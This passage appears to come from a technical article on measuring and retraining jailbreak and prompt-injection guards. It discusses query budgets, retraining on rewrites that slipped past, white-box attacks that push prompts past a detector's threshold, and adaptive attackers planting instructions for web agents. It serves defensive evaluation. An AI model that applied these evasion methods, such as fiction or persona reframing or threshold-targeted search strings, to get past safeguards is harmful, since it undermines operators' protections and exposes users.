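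A limit on flags also changes the success curve. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of passing the guard and the operator suspends an account after ten flags, the chance of a pass before suspension is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With a limit of five, the chance falls to 23%. The operator can therefore make a refinement loop less likely to succeed without improving the guard, although an attacker can open more accounts.

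But a strict limit requires a low false positive rate. At the 5% rate of the bookshop's guard, a customer would reach ten flags after about 200 harmless messages. At 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged, it would take about 20,000.

### What a study should report

For its query count to be comparable with those of other studies, a study should report:

- separate totals for calls to the target model, the guard, the attacker model and the judge, including calls made in preparation or training;
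- whether blocked messages, off-topic checks and retries are part of those totals;
- the maximum number of attempts, the stopping rule, and the success rate at several smaller budgets;
- the average number of calls over all requests, including the failures;
- the number of flagged messages, and whether the accounts were exempt from suspension;
- the success rate when the original requests are repeated the same number of times, under the same judge.

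## Retraining guards on rewritten prompts

A company that runs a refinement loop against its own guard collects prompts that the guard missed, and can use them to retrain the guard.

1. **Search.** Run a loop against the current guard and keep the rewrites that pass.
2. **Label.** Confirm that each rewrite still asks for the harmful help, and add harmless prompts.
3. **Retrain.** Update the guard on the new examples, mixed with older ones so that it doesn't lose what it had learned.
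4. **Search again.** Run a fresh search against the new guard, with the same budget, on requests kept out of training. Measure the false positive rate as well.

Mistakes in the second step carry over into the guard. If a rewrite drifts to a harmless subject but keeps its harmful label, the guard learns to block harmless prompts, much as false wins mislead an attacker in training.

The fourth step is the one studies most often leave out. Suppose an assistant must not give cake recipes, and a loop gets past its input guard on 60 of 100 requests, mostly with stories about an old baker and an apprentice. The company retrains the guard on those 60 rewrites, and it then flags 57 of them (95%). When the company runs the loop again, the attacker model switches to letters from a grandmother and gets past the guard on 45 requests. That is 15 fewer than before, so retraining helped, but the 95% mostly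 measures how well the guard recognizes stories it was retrained on. Measuring its robustness requires running the loop against the retrained guard.

Keeping some of the old rewrites out of training makes them a fairer test of the retrained guard, but not equivalent to running the attacker against that guard. The old rewrites came from a search for gaps in the old guard, and an attacker who faces the new guard will look for different gaps.

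### Prompt Guard after training on GAP's prompts

Schwartz and colleagues carried out the first three steps for Prompt Guard, Meta's small jailbreak detector, although their search did not include a guard. A language model turned written moderation policies into 1,087 harmless and 1,084 harmful prompts. GAP then rewrote the harmful ones, succeeding on all but five, and the team fine-tuned Prompt Guard on 70% of the resulting collection. They tested it on the finished prompts they had used to compare detectors.

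| Prompts | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 50% | 68% |
| Nonsense suffixes | 99% | 100% |
| Varied templates | 100% | 100% |
| TAP | 22% | 66% |
| GAP | 16% | 70% |

The retrained guard caught 33 of TAP's 50 prompts, up from 11, and 35 of GAP's, up from 8. It had trained only on GAP's rewrites, so the gain on TAP's prompts shows that it learned more than GAP's style. The two loops are similar, though, and a less similar attack would be a harder test.

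Schwartz and colleagues report no new search against the retrained guard. The 70% therefore describes prompts that GAP wrote without trying to evade it.

The false positive rates fell on two test sets and rose on the third.

| Test set | Detection, before / after | False positives, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GAP's own test set | 64.6% / 86.1% | 96.2% / 4.7% |
| ToxicChat | 14.0% / 88.4% | 95.0% / 6.1% |
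| OpenAI's moderation set | 39.2% / 59.4% | 43.6% / 56.1% |

Before retraining, Prompt Guard flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones on all three sets, so an operator with a working guard shouldn't expect the false positive rate to fall by 90 points. On OpenAI's set, the retrained guard was barely better than chance because it flagged harmful and harmless text at almost the same rate.

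The retrained guard's 93.8% accuracy on ToxicChat also makes it look better than it is. Judging by the reported rates, only about 2% of the prompts in that test were harmful, so a guard that never flagged anything would have been about 98% accurate. About four in five of the prompts that the retrained guard flagged were harmless.

Schwartz and colleagues also report no guard trained on the same collection with the harmful prompts in their original wording, a control that would have been easy to add because they already had the data. Some of the improvement may come from training on any suitable set of harmful and harmless prompts, rather than from GAP's rewrites.

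### A new attack on a patched detector

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, ran both kinds of test. Their detector, LADE, doesn't train a classifier. It reads the probabilities that the target model gives to 500 selected tokens as the first token of its answer, and compares them with stored values for known harmful requests. If $x(q)$ is the list of probabilities for a prompt $q$, and $x_1, \dots, x_5$ are the five nearest stored lists, the distance is

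$$d(q) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \lVert x(q) - x_j \rVert,$$

and LADE blocks the prompt if $d(q)$ is at or below a threshold.

LADE initially missed many prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Lee and colleagues stored the values for some of the missed prompts in a new collection, and blocked any prompt close to either that collection or the original one. Like retraining, this uses missed attacks to improve the detector, but it changes no model weights. Detection of AutoDAN prompts left out of the new collection rose from 42.0% to 93.5%, while the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from 2.22% to 5.42%.

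They then ran a new white-box attack on the patched detector, with Llama 3 8B as the target model. The attacker knew the selected tokens, the stored values and the threshold, and searched for a short string that would both draw a harmful answer from the target model and push $d(q)$ above the threshold. The patched detector's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 0.960 to 0.480, while the original detector's fell to 0.240.

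The patch doubled detection under the new attack but still missed more than half of the prompts. Someone who saw only the 93.5% result on old prompts would have expected far better protection. The comparison with the original detector also favors the patch, because the patched version blocks everything the original blocks and more, so it could not have done worse on identical prompts.

A single new attack also gives an uncertain measure of robustness. In the main white-box test, on 50 prompts, the original detector scored 0.480 rather than 0.240, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on how the attack was run. In that test, the same type of attack cut WildGuard's detection rate from 99.7% to 22% and Llama Guard 3's from 100% to 2%. All these figures measure whether prompts got past the classifier, not whether they produced harmful answers. An attacker who sees only verdicts would probably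 do worse.

### WARD: three cycles against an adaptive attacker

Some researchers repeat the search and the retraining several times. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a guard that protects web agents, models that browse and click on a user's behalf. The guard looks for instructions planted in a web page to hijack the agent, rather than for users who want harmful help, so the results apply to ordinary guards only by analogy.

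The team first trained two small guards, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on about 177,000 examples, and then on pages with text aimed at the guard itself. Next, it ran three cycles of adversarial training, each on a different set of websites. In each cycle, the attacker model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a malicious instruction to suit a page. A validator threw out instructions that were implausible or no longer malicious, and the guard classified the rest.

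After a failure, the attacker model could read the guard's reasoning and try again, up to five times per page. It also kept notes on what had worked elsewhere on the same site. Once ten instructions per site had got past the guard, the team trained the guard on them and on harmless pages. The guard received 1 point for giving the correct verdict and correctly locating the instruction, half a point for the correct verdict alone, and nothing otherwise.

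The test used the same attacker model on new websites. The table gives the share of test cases in which at least one attempt passed the guard.

| Guard | Before the cycles, 10 attempts | After, 5 attempts | After, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 28.75% | near zero | 5.62% |
| 2 billion parameters | 21.88% | near zero | 3.12% |

This test used a fresh search and showed a large improvement. But the guard did best at five attempts, the same limit the attacker had in training, and successful attacks appeared when the limit doubled. The results don't show how quickly successes would accumulate over 50 or 100 attempts. The guard had also trained against this same attacker, so the test may miss approaches that the attacker rarely tries.

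Cao and colleagues therefore also tested the guards against an attack that was not used in training. The attack used GPT-5.1 as the attacker model and evolved a population of ten candidates over up to five generations, on text tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Across 1,700 cases, it succeeded on average 3.23% of the time against the smaller guard and 3.08% against the larger one. It succeeded about 92% of the time against two other defences, PromptArmor and the original Prompt Guard.

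This is stronger evidence than the first test because both the attacker and the tasks were new. It doesn't show how much the three cycles contributed, since the comparison leaves out the guards from before the cycles. The comparison also leaves out false positive rates for the text tasks, so on those tasks a guard that flagged anything resembling an instruction would have looked just as robust.

On harmless web tasks, both guards flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of the agents' steps, and the agents' success rate fell by less than half a percentage point. These are good results for the finished guards, but Cao and colleagues don't give the false positive rate before the adversarial training cycles, so the training's effect on it is unknown.

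### Joint training against harmful requests

*DARWIN* applies a similar cycle to guards that look for harmful requests. Its guard starts from Qwen3Guard and trains against an attacker that combines strategies from a growing collection. The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, trying to get the first kind blocked and the second kind passed. It makes a limited number of attempts at each prompt $x$, and the first disguised version that the guard misclassifies becomes the training example $\tilde{x}$. If every attempt fails, the last one is used instead. Training minimises the average of

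$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y\bigr) + \mathrm{CE}\bigl(G_\theta(x), y\bigr),$$

where $G_\theta$ is the guard, $y$ is the correct label, and the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is large when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. The second term keeps the guard accurate on undisguised prompts.

*DARWIN* reports an average detection rate of 95.0% over nine benchmarks. The guard passed nearly 100% of prompts in six harmless collections and did better than the guards it was compared with on two benchmarks of harmless prompts that guards often block by mistake. The benchmarks are fixed, so the 95.0% shows that the guard detects a broad range of harmful prompts, but not that it would withstand an attacker searching for new rewrites to evade it.

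Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, put a limit on false positives into the training itself. Most of their work concerns code security, but in one experiment they trained prompt rewriters and guards together. The main part of a guard's reward for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{\pi_y}\left(\frac{1 - (1-p)^2}{2} - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{false positive}]\right),$$

where $p$ is the guard's confidence in the correct label and $\pi_y$ is the share of training prompts with that label. A guard that confidently misses a harmful prompt earns nothing, while one that blocks a harmless prompt also pays a penalty $\lambda$. Training raises $\lambda$ whenever the false positive rate exceeds a chosen limit.

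Pahwa and colleagues trained four rewriters and four guards at once and regularly replaced the weakest. A single pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which neither side learns much. The guard's reward can keep rising because the attacker has stopped improving, so a rising reward is not evidence that the guard is robust. Their method cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, as scored by a judge not used in training.

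Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a chat model together, without a separate guard. They found that the chat model became more robust when it trained against an attacker with 14 billion parameters than against one with 7 billion. It also answered more of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in the XSTest collection than models trained with two rival methods, so the extra robustness didn't require refusing more of them.

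Robustness to the attacker used in training is the least informative result. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes its model's resistance to its own attacker as "expected". *DARWIN* tested every chat model released by two other joint-training projects, Lifelong Safety Alignment and MAGIC, with an attack that was new to those models, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each one. A fresh search should therefore include at least one attacker that the guard has not encountered.

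### Harmless fiction and professional questions

A guard retrained on persona and fiction rewrites may learn to flag the framing rather than the intent, because the framing is easier to learn. Suppose the company in the cake example trains its guard on 1,000 recipe requests, all disguised as stories, and 1,000 plain harmless questions. A guard that flags every story gets all 2,000 right. It would also get a perfect score on test prompts made the same way, but it would block every customer who asks for a bedtime story about a bakery. If the company adds 1,000 harmless stories, a guard that flags every story gets only two-thirds of the prompts right, so it has to learn something else.

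GAP's training set had the same imbalance, since its harmful prompts were rewritten and its harmless ones were left plain. The harmless prompts in its test set were plain too, so the 4.7% false positive rate there wouldn't reflect the problem. The rise on OpenAI's moderation set may result from this imbalance, though Schwartz and colleagues don't break those errors down by kind of text. *DARWIN* addresses the imbalance directly by disguising both kinds of prompt.

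An overall false positive rate can also hide the damage. If 2% of harmless traffic is fiction and a retrained guard starts blocking half of it, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point, but the service becomes much less useful to novelists. Operators need separate rates for fiction, medicine, law, security and any other field their customers work in.

Lee and colleagues measured some of these rates for LADE, and they varied widely with the target model.

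| Harmless questions | Blocked with Llama 3 8B | Blocked with Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Law | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| Health | 3.9% | 12.8% |

They don't give the same breakdown for the patched detector, whose overall rate of mistaken blocks had more than doubled.

Even a balanced training set leaves hard cases. A request for a scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice is harmless if the scene can stay vague, but it breaks the policy if the quantities and baking time have to be right. The two prompts may differ by half a sentence. Adding harmless stories to an input guard's training data helps only if some of them are this similar to prompts that break the policy.

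The guard can't verify a user's job, so a legitimate request with professional framing can be identical to a malicious one. If a nurse and someone planning a poisoning send the same question about a dangerous dose, retraining can only change which of the two the guard gets wrong. Separating them requires information from outside the prompt, such as a verified account, or a policy on how much detail anyone may have.

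A guard can err by blocking harmless prompts or by missing harmful ones, so the right mix of training data changes from one round to the next. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guard that was updated repeatedly as new techniques appeared, including role-play framing. Before each update, an automated check identifies the deployed version's errors and rebalances the new training data to correct them. If a guard had begun to block harmless role-play, the check would add more examples of harmless role-play, even if the update was meant to catch a new attack.
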